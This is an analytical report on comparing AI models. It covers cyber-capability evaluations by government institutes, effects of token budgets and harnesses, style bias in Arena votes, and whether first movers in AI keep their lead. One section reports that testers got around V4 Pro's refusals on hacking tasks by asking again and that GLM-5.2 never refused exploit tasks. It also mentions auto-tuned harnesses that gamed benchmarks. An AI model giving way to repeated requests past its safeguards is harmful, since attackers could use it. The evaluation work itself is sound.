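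These results are compatible because Arena voters judged web pages, while the two institutes measured attacks. Comparisons become misleading when they use one measure for an older model and another for a newer one. Axios cited CAISI's finding that V4 Pro lagged by eight months and wrote that K3's arrival suggested this lead might have collapsed. But much of the evidence for K3 was its Arena rank, and CAISI had not yet tested K3 on the suite it used to estimate the eight-month lag.

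### The British institute's cyber gap

Giving successive models the same tests is a fairer way to track the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) does this for hacking, and estimates that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

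AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open models were further behind on "The Last Ones", which AISI ran ten times with each model. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was released.

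V4 Pro's lag therefore differed by more than two months between two kinds of hacking test at the same institute. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't carry out a particular attack or because it lost track of a long plan. A buyer of coding agents might care a lot about which it was, since losing track would affect long tasks of any kind.

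Only 8 of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models would match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Elicitation and token budgets

Besides the effort setting, the evaluator's token limit can change a model's score. On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from the latest Japanese financial certification exams, some models lost points because they reached the limit before finishing their answers. Their scores therefore reflect the limit as well as their knowledge of finance.

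Developers tend to choose the settings that suit their own model. Mowshowitz says in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's published scores for K3 are all at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. He thinks K3 is probably better on benchmarks than in practice. gleech makes a stronger complaint about an earlier Kimi model, whose scores came from a "heavy" mode in which eight copies worked in parallel and another combined their answers. Customers couldn't get that mode through Moonshot's API.

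DeepSeek's report shows that even an honest comparison can be messy. For mathematics, DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a special prompt asking for a rigorous proof of the answer. It left some scores for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because those models' servers were too busy to respond, and it skipped GPT-5.4 on the long-document tests because many requests to that model failed.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that if nine choices in a test's setup each lowered a model's performance by 5 percent and the losses multiplied, the model would keep only 63 percent of its performance. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so a good harness may make up for a poor prompt.

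Evaluators usually give every model the same number of tokens, which favors expensive models. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Those 71 attempts would almost certainly include a success if V4 Pro could do the task one time in ten, but they wouldn't help if it could never do the task. Comparing the models at equal cost could therefore shrink the gap on some tasks and leave it unchanged on others.

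AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it didn't look for the prompts and settings that suit them best. An attacker with a particular target would have more reason to look for them.

### Safeguards on and off

Both governments' testers switched off the American models' filters against dangerous requests. That is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but it is less useful for finding out what a criminal with an ordinary account can do, since the filters may stop a stronger model that would otherwise succeed.

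CAISI checked GLM-5.2's refusals separately. On ten ExploitBench tasks, with each developer's public safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. It did refuse most openly malicious requests. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got around this by asking again.

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the filters around the American models but did not remove the reluctance that their developers had trained into them. It also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, though anyone who has the weights can remove them. Both the American models and GLM-5.2 may therefore have scored somewhat below what they could achieve.

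### Out-of-date comparison models

The choice of rival can change the headline even if nothing else about the test changes. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published scores of 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Mythos Preview. K3 was thus 6 points behind a model that was seven weeks old, and 44 points behind the average of the unnamed American models in the joint assessment. (The two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 had 21 percent in the earlier report and 24 in the later one.)

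CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro are a backward-looking lag, so a stronger rival makes the model look worse without lengthening them.

Developers often compare their models with weaker rivals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, compares the largest with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of these was the best American model by then. The report gives results for Terra at high effort but for the other two at maximum effort. On one test of tool use, the new model beat Terra and came close to the other two, so the order might have been different if all three had used the same setting. These may be sensible rivals for a much smaller and cheaper model, but beating one of them doesn't put a developer at the frontier.

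Academic papers often test models that trail the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 12,668 papers that tested language models and found that the median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of testing. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so that gap represents about nine months of progress. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so the dates behind this figure are largely estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Readers also often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get good results from the models. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, only 21 percent said whether reasoning was switched on.

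On December 8, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched Mythos 5 on new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro in October, so AISI concluded that the gap of 4 to 7 months had broadly held, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily think it had closed.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That difference is far too small to show which model is better. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so in tests that AISI reported a week earlier. K3.1 Pro had caught up with the best closed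 models of June, but closed models had improved further by December.

### The interests of those who measure

According to gleech, everyone has a stake in how Chinese models are judged. The Chinese developers are selling their models. Gleech thinks some Americans play down Chinese models out of wounded pride, while others talk them up to argue either against regulation at home or for it internationally.

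CAISI is part of NIST, an institute within the US Department of Commerce. When CAISI evaluated three older DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." In China, the state newspaper China Daily called a gap of around 3 percent the lowest on record.

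CAISI's interest in the result doesn't prove its findings wrong, and it has published some that don't suit its department. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on 5 of 7 benchmarks. It also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, in hacking ability. AISI found the same two models level on its short tasks. Britain is an American ally, so AISI isn't neutral, but it used its own tasks and had no obvious reason to favor a Chinese company.

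People who comment on test results can also have a commercial interest in them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took AISI's results as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well than closed models. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI's results fit his interpretation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that developers had trained the open models less on long tasks.

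Outsiders could settle more of these disputes if evaluators published the records of individual runs. A reader could then see whether V4 Pro failed a PortBench task because it wrote a bad program or because it ran out of tokens. For private tests, an evaluator could release the records for a few tasks and then retire those tasks.

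## How to separate a model's capability from the product built around it

Even a full record of a run may not show whether the model or its harness caused it to succeed or fail. This distinction matters in a race because a rival can probably copy a good harness much sooner than it can train a better model.

### The layers between a network and its user

A developer first trains a network to predict text, then makes choices in at least five other layers before a user gets a result.

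| Layer | What the developer chooses | Strict reading of capability | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Which answers and habits to reward | Counts | Counts |
| Reasoning budget | How long the model can think before answering | Same for every model | Counts |
| Harness | Tools, instructions, memory, when to stop | Same for every model | Counts |
| Interface | Layout, speed, how people ask for things | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
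| Distribution | Price, default settings, where people find it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Strictly defined, capability is what the trained network can do when every model has the same reasoning budget and harness. This definition is needed to judge which company trained the better network. Judging what an attacker could do requires a broader definition, the most that anyone can get out of the network with whatever tools and computing time help.

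Further training changes the network, so it counts toward the model's capability either way. Outsiders would struggle to exclude its effects, because developers of closed models rarely give access to the network as it was before that training.

The reasoning budget is harder to assign to either the model or the product. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), more reasoning failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Evaluators also may not get the budget they ask for. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes a test in which one hosting company never received the effort setting, so an open-weight model performed the same at all three levels.

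There is also a theoretical argument for counting the harness. A network does a limited amount of computation each time it runs, but a harness can run it many times and keep notes in between. For example, a harness can check whether any route connects two cities by having the model look up one road at a time. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, 2026) proves that, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, no single pass through a network of fixed depth can do the equivalent in general. In the paper's experiments, models trained to imitate a harness's work did significantly worse than the harness. If the conjecture is true, the strict reading leaves out some abilities that more training could not give the network.

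### Running every model in every harness

The basic experiment is to run each model in each harness on the same tasks. The results below are invented. Model A's maker sells it with harness X, and model B's maker sells it with harness Y.

| Invented scores | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Model B | 52 | 74 | 63 |
| Average | 56 | 70 | 63 |

As products, B leads A by 74 to 60. But the models' averages are equal, and each model wins in its own maker's harness. To see where the 14 points come from, an analyst can split every score into four parts:

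score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The overall average is 63. A model's effect is its own average minus 63, which is 0 for both models. A harness's effect is its average minus 63, which is −7 for X and +7 for Y. The interaction is what remains, and it measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other. Without interaction, A in X would score 63 + 0 − 7 = 56. It scores 60, so the interaction is +4. It is also +4 for B in Y, and −4 for each model in the other's harness.

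Both products get the same 4-point bonus for a good match, so the bonuses cancel. The whole 14-point lead comes from harness Y being better than harness X.

If an analyst changes the model and the harness one at a time, the measured effect of each depends on which they change first. Starting from model A in harness X, switching to harness Y adds 6 points, and then replacing A with model B adds 8. Replacing the model first loses 8 points, and then switching the harness adds 22. The makers of A and B could therefore each truthfully claim that their own model is 8 points better.

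The averages also depend on which harnesses the experiment includes. A would have the higher average if the analyst added a third harness that suited it.

### What harness swaps have found

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts in total at a cost of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The invented models differ in the same way, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made BrowserUse or SeeAct.

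The harness swap with the largest effect was on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 33 percent in a general-purpose harness and 42 percent in CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* reports 78 percent for the same model in Anthropic's own coding harness, at about half the cost of CORE-Agent. On this test, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code therefore added 36 points, as much as upgrading from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 within Claude Code.

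*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted the leaderboard's team with the higher score only about a week after the team had published the lower one. The team spent three days checking his results, fixed a few grading errors, and declared the benchmark solved.

Other harness swaps made less difference. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites results for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1 percent in one harness, using 257 million input tokens, and 57.8 percent in another, using 4 million. The gap is about five tasks. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

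Some harnesses help nearly every model. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested six models on Terminal-Bench in a harness that an automatic search had developed with a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex. All six improved, by between 4 and 23 points. This is mostly a harness effect, though the wide range suggests that the gain also depends somewhat on how well the harness suits the model.

### How much of the difference is luck

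Most of these comparisons use one run of each model in each harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) added the missing control by running the same model in the same harness again. It tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13 percent of outcomes switched between pass and fail when the same run was repeated, 13 percent when the harness changed, and 26 percent when the model changed. No harness was best overall. With only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points between two harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time.

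Liu and Han did find some real interactions between model and harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the model Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit and OpenCode didn't. But on the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

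Some early runs in which the agents could use the web had to be discarded, because in 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts the agent had downloaded the real fix from GitHub. A harness with a good search tool would have scored very well on that test by helping the model find existing fixes.

The harness mattered much less in Liu and Han's study than on CORE-Bench because they compared three mature harnesses, and the largest effects tend to appear when one harness is poor, badly connected to the benchmark or has little room for conversation history. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model. But Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73 percent with a full one. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave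 a model very little room for its conversation history. A harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Stronger models also seem to depend less on the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once each. Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the weakest, ranged from 26 to 65 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, ranged from 67 to 73.

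### Why more tasks don't settle it

Testers usually respond to uncertainty by adding tasks, but Hardy and colleagues show that this can't fix a shortage of harnesses. They analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the true ones. In simplified form,

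reliability = M ÷ (M + P/h + T)

M is the variation between models that persists whichever harness is used, P is the variation that arises because some models work better with particular harnesses, and h is the number of harnesses. T is the remaining noise, which shrinks toward zero as testers add tasks, but P/h shrinks only if they add harnesses.

Each benchmark in the main analysis had only two or three harnesses. As a result, the benchmarks ranked products (a particular model in a particular harness) with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Online Mind2Web was the least reliable for ranking models, because Claude and OpenAI models did better in different harnesses. Even infinitely many tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, since P/h would still be about five and a half times as large as M. These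 estimates are rough because they come from so few harnesses, but a leaderboard can clearly be very good at ranking products and poor at ranking models.

### Separating the answer from its presentation

The interface needs different methods, because what matters there is people's reactions and not whether a task succeeds. Arena's blind votes don't hide an answer's length or formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the formula behind Arena's ratings:

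P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference sways voters. For length, z starts as the difference in token counts divided by their total. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02. LMSYS then rescales z and estimates β and γ together from the votes.

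Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less each for lists, headers and bold type. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56 percent of votes. That advantage is as large as the American lead over China in Arena's March 2026 ratings, which already adjusted for style.

The correction changed some ranks considerably. Models share a rank when their ratings are too close to separate.

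| Model | Rank before style control | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control can also remove too much. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answers may be both longer and better, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't fully separate the two. The right correction depends on the task. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site went back to uncorrected ratings for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

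The method also can't catch every way of pleasing voters. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended it to emojis and emotional tone. Arena said, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had trained the model itself to respond in a style meant to please voters. That style wasn't part of the interface, but it didn't mean that the model could do harder tasks.

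### Letting users choose inside one product

When one product offers models from several makers, the interface is the same for all of them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users can switch models at any time. Sometimes it shows a second answer from another model chosen at random, hides both models' names, and prompts users to pick the better answer.

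GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in the application, but it only tied for third in the blind comparisons, where GPT-5 Chat came first. The interface can't explain the difference, because it was the same for every model. Habit, a default setting, or GPT-4.1's release almost four months before GPT-5 Chat might explain it. Usage is therefore not a clean measure of preference, even when models share an interface.

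Length, formatting and loading time also affected the blind votes. Answers won 67 percent of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their rival and 20 percent when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they thought the model was working harder. After Scale AI corrected for all three factors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ranked lower partly because they often returned plain text without formatting, which OpenAI could fix in its own app without changing the models.

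A developer can also change the interface and keep the model the same. Ideally, it gives the new interface to a random half of its users and compares the two groups. Suppose people with the new interface go from 10 messages a week to 14, while the others go from 10 to 11. The interface then accounts for 3 of the 4 extra messages, because use grew by 1 message without it. Companies presumably run many such tests, but outsiders usually see only a public launch in which several things change at once, as happened with ChatGPT.

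### Models trained together with their harness

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that the model and the harness are separate, which is less and less true. To train a model on coding tasks by reinforcement learning, a developer has to give it tools, so the training takes place inside some harness. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training makes whatever worked more likely next time. Along with general skill, the model can learn the harness's conventions, such as the exact format of the command for editing a file.

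A model trained in one harness may do badly in another. Liu and Han cite a study in which models lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them out of the harness they had learned from, while models without that training varied much less. In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers improved a model and its harness together, then tested the model in a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. The original model fixed 34.7 percent of the bugs there, but after training on worked examples it fixed only 24.7 percent. The same trained model fixed 35.0 percent in the harness developed alongside it. Many of its failures in mini-SWE-agent came from stopping without submitting a fix, which happened 155 times there and 64 times in its own harness.

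Removing the harness doesn't necessarily recover the old model. *JoMoHa* (2026) reports a case in which a model trained alongside a changing harness did not return to its earlier performance when the harness was removed. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), by contrast, models absorbed their harness's methods and then performed as well or better without it. On a legal test, putting the harness back hindered them.

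Harnesses can be just as specialized as models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used an automatic method to build a harness for each of several models, and each model improved most with its own harness. The harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered another model's success rate by 12 points but raised a third model's by 24.

Most of this evidence comes from small or open-weight models in research projects, and the best commercial models seem more adaptable. On the 274 tasks in Harness-Bench, all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored about 2 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's own Codex. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger, easier set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but that difference may be due to chance.

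Moonshot's models are a possible exception. Kimi K3 scored 60 in Claude Code on Harness-Bench, though its average across harnesses and Claude Code's average across models predicted about 67. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found that an earlier Kimi model did somewhat better on average in both Moonshot's own harness and OpenCode than in Claude Code. Training may not be the reason, because Claude Code reaches other companies' models through translation software, at least in Liu and Han's setup, and faults in that software would also lower their scores.

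Developers can reduce the problem by training in several harnesses. *Harness-S* (2026) did this with a small model, which kept its advantage over differently trained versions in two harnesses it hadn't trained in. It still scored lower in those two than in the ones it had trained in.

### One common harness or the best for each

An evaluator comparing models can run them all in a common harness, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that every model gets the same tools and instructions and other testers can repeat the experiment. Epoch AI thinks a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models. Terminal-Bench comes with its own harness, Terminus 2, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as model-agnostic. But no harness is equally familiar to every model, so a common one can make a model look weaker than it is when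 used as its maker intended.

Testing each model in its best harness measures what customers and attackers can get from it. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the frontier can do. But the result also reflects engineering, including the evaluator's own, so a company with a hundred people working on its harness will do well even if its model is ordinary.

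Tuning a harness for each model also makes it easy to overfit to the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined harnesses that an AI system had improved automatically and attributed 89 percent of the gain, on average, to overfitting. Some harnesses contained ready-made solutions to the benchmark's problems. In the most extreme cases, the harness had stopped calling the model, so its score was no evidence about any model. Choosing among existing harnesses is safer, but it produced smaller gains in Yao and colleagues' tests. Compared with using one shared harness, choosing one for each model raised the share of new tasks completed fully by about 2.6 percentage points and hardly changed the average score.

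The choice of harness can decide which model leads. In the invented example, A leads by 8 points when both models run in harness X, and B leads by 8 when both run in Y. Both models do best in Y, so B also leads by 8 when each runs in its best harness. B leads by 14 when each runs in its own maker's harness.

The usual remedy is to report both kinds of result, with the harness's name and version next to each score. Snorkel AI does part of this on its software engineering leaderboard, which lists the model, harness, effort level and version in separate columns. GPT-6 Astra solved 31.6 percent of the checkpoints at very high effort and 29.1 percent at medium effort, which cost about a third as much. But the two runs used different releases of Codex, so the 2.5-point difference may not be due to effort alone. Liu and Han would also repeat each run to show how much scores vary by chance.

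Harness-Bench makes this possible for an American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Chinese one, Kimi K3. On the general tasks, Sol beat K3 in all seven harnesses, by 1.3 to 11.6 points. It led by 4.6 points on average, and by 3.6 when each model used its best harness. Sol was therefore probably the more capable model on those tasks, but a tester who used only Claude Code would have reported more than twice the average gap. On a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media, K3 won in three harnesses and Sol in four. With so few tasks and only one run of each, the results don't show which model was better at that kind of work.

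## Whether being first gives a lasting advantage

The advantage of being first in AI may not last if rivals can copy a harness quickly and match a model within months. For decades before ChatGPT, business researchers debated whether first movers in other industries keep their advantage.

### The theory

In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) sorted a pioneer's possible advantages into three kinds. A pioneer may hold a technological lead because it has more practice or wins a patent. It may acquire scarce inputs, such as raw materials or good locations, before anyone else wants them. Its customers may also find it costly to switch to a later brand. In *First mover advantage*, an entry for a 2010 encyclopedia, Lieberman added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

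Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on what the pioneer spent on research and on teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait until it is clear which technology works. A change in technology can give them a way into the market, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has invested in the old technology and is used to working with it.

Lieberman's entry gives reasons to expect little from some of these advantages in AI. He writes that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to overtake the pioneer, and that securing scarce inputs early seldom helps much in practice. He also warns against confusing timing with skill, since a company good enough to be first might have done just as well by entering second.

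### Why the historical evidence conflicts

Until the early 1990s, most studies found that pioneers had an advantage. Many relied on a database called PIMS, in which someone at each business said whether it had been "one of the pioneers", an early follower or a late entrant. In one such study of consumer goods, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants.

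Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distrusted these data because PIMS included only businesses that had survived, and 52 percent of them called themselves pioneers. They instead studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using articles and books written while each market was young. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category. They could not identify that firm in 14 old categories, such as soap and flour, so their main results come from the other 36.

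| Group | Average market share | Failed | Leading the market when studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described pioneers (PIMS) | about 30% | Not included | Almost half |
| First firms to sell | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| First firms to sell, survivors only | 19% | – | 21% |
| Early leaders | 28% | 8% | 53% |

Survivorship explains about half of the 20-point difference between the first two rows. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and had no market share. The 19 survivors averaged 19 percent, but the average for all 36 was 10 percent. A researcher who looked only at surviving firms would get an average nearly twice as high.

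Golder and Tellis think most of the other half comes from the definition of a pioneer. They looked separately at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after World War II. Their average share is so close to the PIMS figure that many self-described pioneers may have been early leaders. Once the true pioneer has failed and people have forgotten it, employees of the dominant firm can easily come to believe their company was first. One earlier study named Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years before.

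Lieberman and Montgomery objected in their second review, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998), that Golder and Tellis's categories were too broad. Golder and Tellis treat 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a later entrant. But Thermofax needed coated paper, so one could also say that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection. They argued that if categories can be as narrow as anyone likes, every market leader is the pioneer of its own category, and no evidence could count against the theory of first-mover advantage.

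Lieberman and Montgomery also describe a meta-analysis of 90 tests from 22 studies that found no significant effect from leaving out failed firms, which complicates the survivorship explanation. Other choices in study design mattered a great deal, such as measuring success by market share or ignoring how skilled the firms were. A study with all four of the choices examined, including leaving out failures, had a 99 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 8 percent for a study with none of them. But even studies designed to include failures may miss the earliest ones, a problem Lieberman considers unsolved, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

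Market share also differs from profit, and Golder and Tellis acknowledge that a pioneer could have made good money before it failed. But UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2003 study which found that being first lowers long-run profits on average. It also cites a study of European mobile phone companies, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in both share and profit when the third generation arrived. AI developers face such changes far more often than phone companies do.

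By Golder and Tellis's definitions, OpenAI was probably an early leader in chatbots rather than the pioneer, since Meta and Character.AI had both opened chatbots to the public before ChatGPT. Early leaders in their study rarely failed, and about half still led their markets decades later. If the category is narrowed to free general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT becomes the pioneer, and pioneers had a much worse record. It is also too soon to judge whether OpenAI's lead will last, because the typical pioneer in the postwar categories led its market for five years, and ChatGPT turned four on November 30, 2026.

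### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI's technological leads have mostly been short. Anthropic and Google both launched rival chatbots within four months of ChatGPT. GPT-4 then stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but no model since has stayed there nearly as long. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* that by October 2024, when GPT-4o was five months old, models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equaled it, or narrowly passed it on some benchmarks. OpenAI still had an edge in reasoning because of o1-preview, released the month before, but DeepSeek passed that model in January 2025.

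OpenAI reached every 5-point mark from 135 to 160 on Epoch AI's index before Anthropic did. A company can stay ahead for a long time by winning one short lead after another. Such a streak is evidence of skill, money or good staff, but it doesn't show that being first with ChatGPT helped.

Scarce inputs haven't protected the pioneer much either. Skilled researchers are scarce, but Lieberman and Montgomery point out that employees can leave, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Chips and electricity might protect a pioneer better, since a developer can sign contracts for years of supply. But xAI started later than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and still built what was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026.

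### Whether ChatGPT kept its users

ChatGPT is still first among consumers, but its margin depends on the measure. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of visits to AI chatbots' websites at around 53 percent, down from roughly 76 percent a year earlier. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives a Similarweb figure of 56.4 percent in October. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the world's chatbot users at the end of May, compared with 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude. (PYMNTS dates its first fall below half to March, earlier than Hale's June report suggests.)

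Another estimate suggests that ChatGPT's lead has barely shrunk. The research firm Graphite puts ChatGPT's share at more than 81 percent of all sessions on the websites and apps of six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

These figures could all be right, because website visits exclude app use and user counts don't show how often each person returns. If ChatGPT has 46 percent of users and 81 percent of sessions, its average user opens it about five times as often as a rival's average user opens that rival. This ratio is very rough because the two estimates cover different months and probably different sets of chatbots. But it suggests that many people have tried a second assistant but still do most of their chatting with the first.

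ChatGPT's website visits may even have grown over the year Similarweb measured. They did if total visits to chatbot websites rose by more than 43 percent.

Business customers have been quicker to adopt a rival. *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses* (Nolan, 2025) was already reporting in September 2025 that Claude was ahead in business use. Ramp, which sells expense software, tracks which AI developers its American customers pay. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of them paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had been ahead (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

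OpenAI therefore lost first place in this group while gaining customers. Only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6 percent, about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies. Kharazian's earlier article, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16 percent, up from 8 percent a year before. He suggested that businesses may want different models for different teams, or may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. The overlap has kept growing since then, which fits the first explanation better, though a wave of new trials would also increase it.

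Ramp's customers are not representative of all businesses, and Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* cautions against calling Anthropic the definitive leader. Anthropic's position may not last. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1 percent to 6.3 percent in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. Cheap Chinese models are a smaller threat so far. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on how many businesses paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

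### Memory, default placement and habit

Memory makes switching chatbots a little harder than it once seemed. Anyone can still open another website and type the same question, but an assistant that has kept notes on someone's work, family and preferences can give better answers than a new one. The loss from switching is probably modest for now, because a user can ask the old assistant to write down what it knows and paste the result into the new one. It would be larger for a company that has connected an assistant to its files and written instructions for hundreds of tasks.

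A chatbot's memory of its users does little to stop them from adding a second assistant. PYMNTS describes consumers who use several chatbots and switch between them depending on the task, so each chatbot may store information about a different part of their lives.

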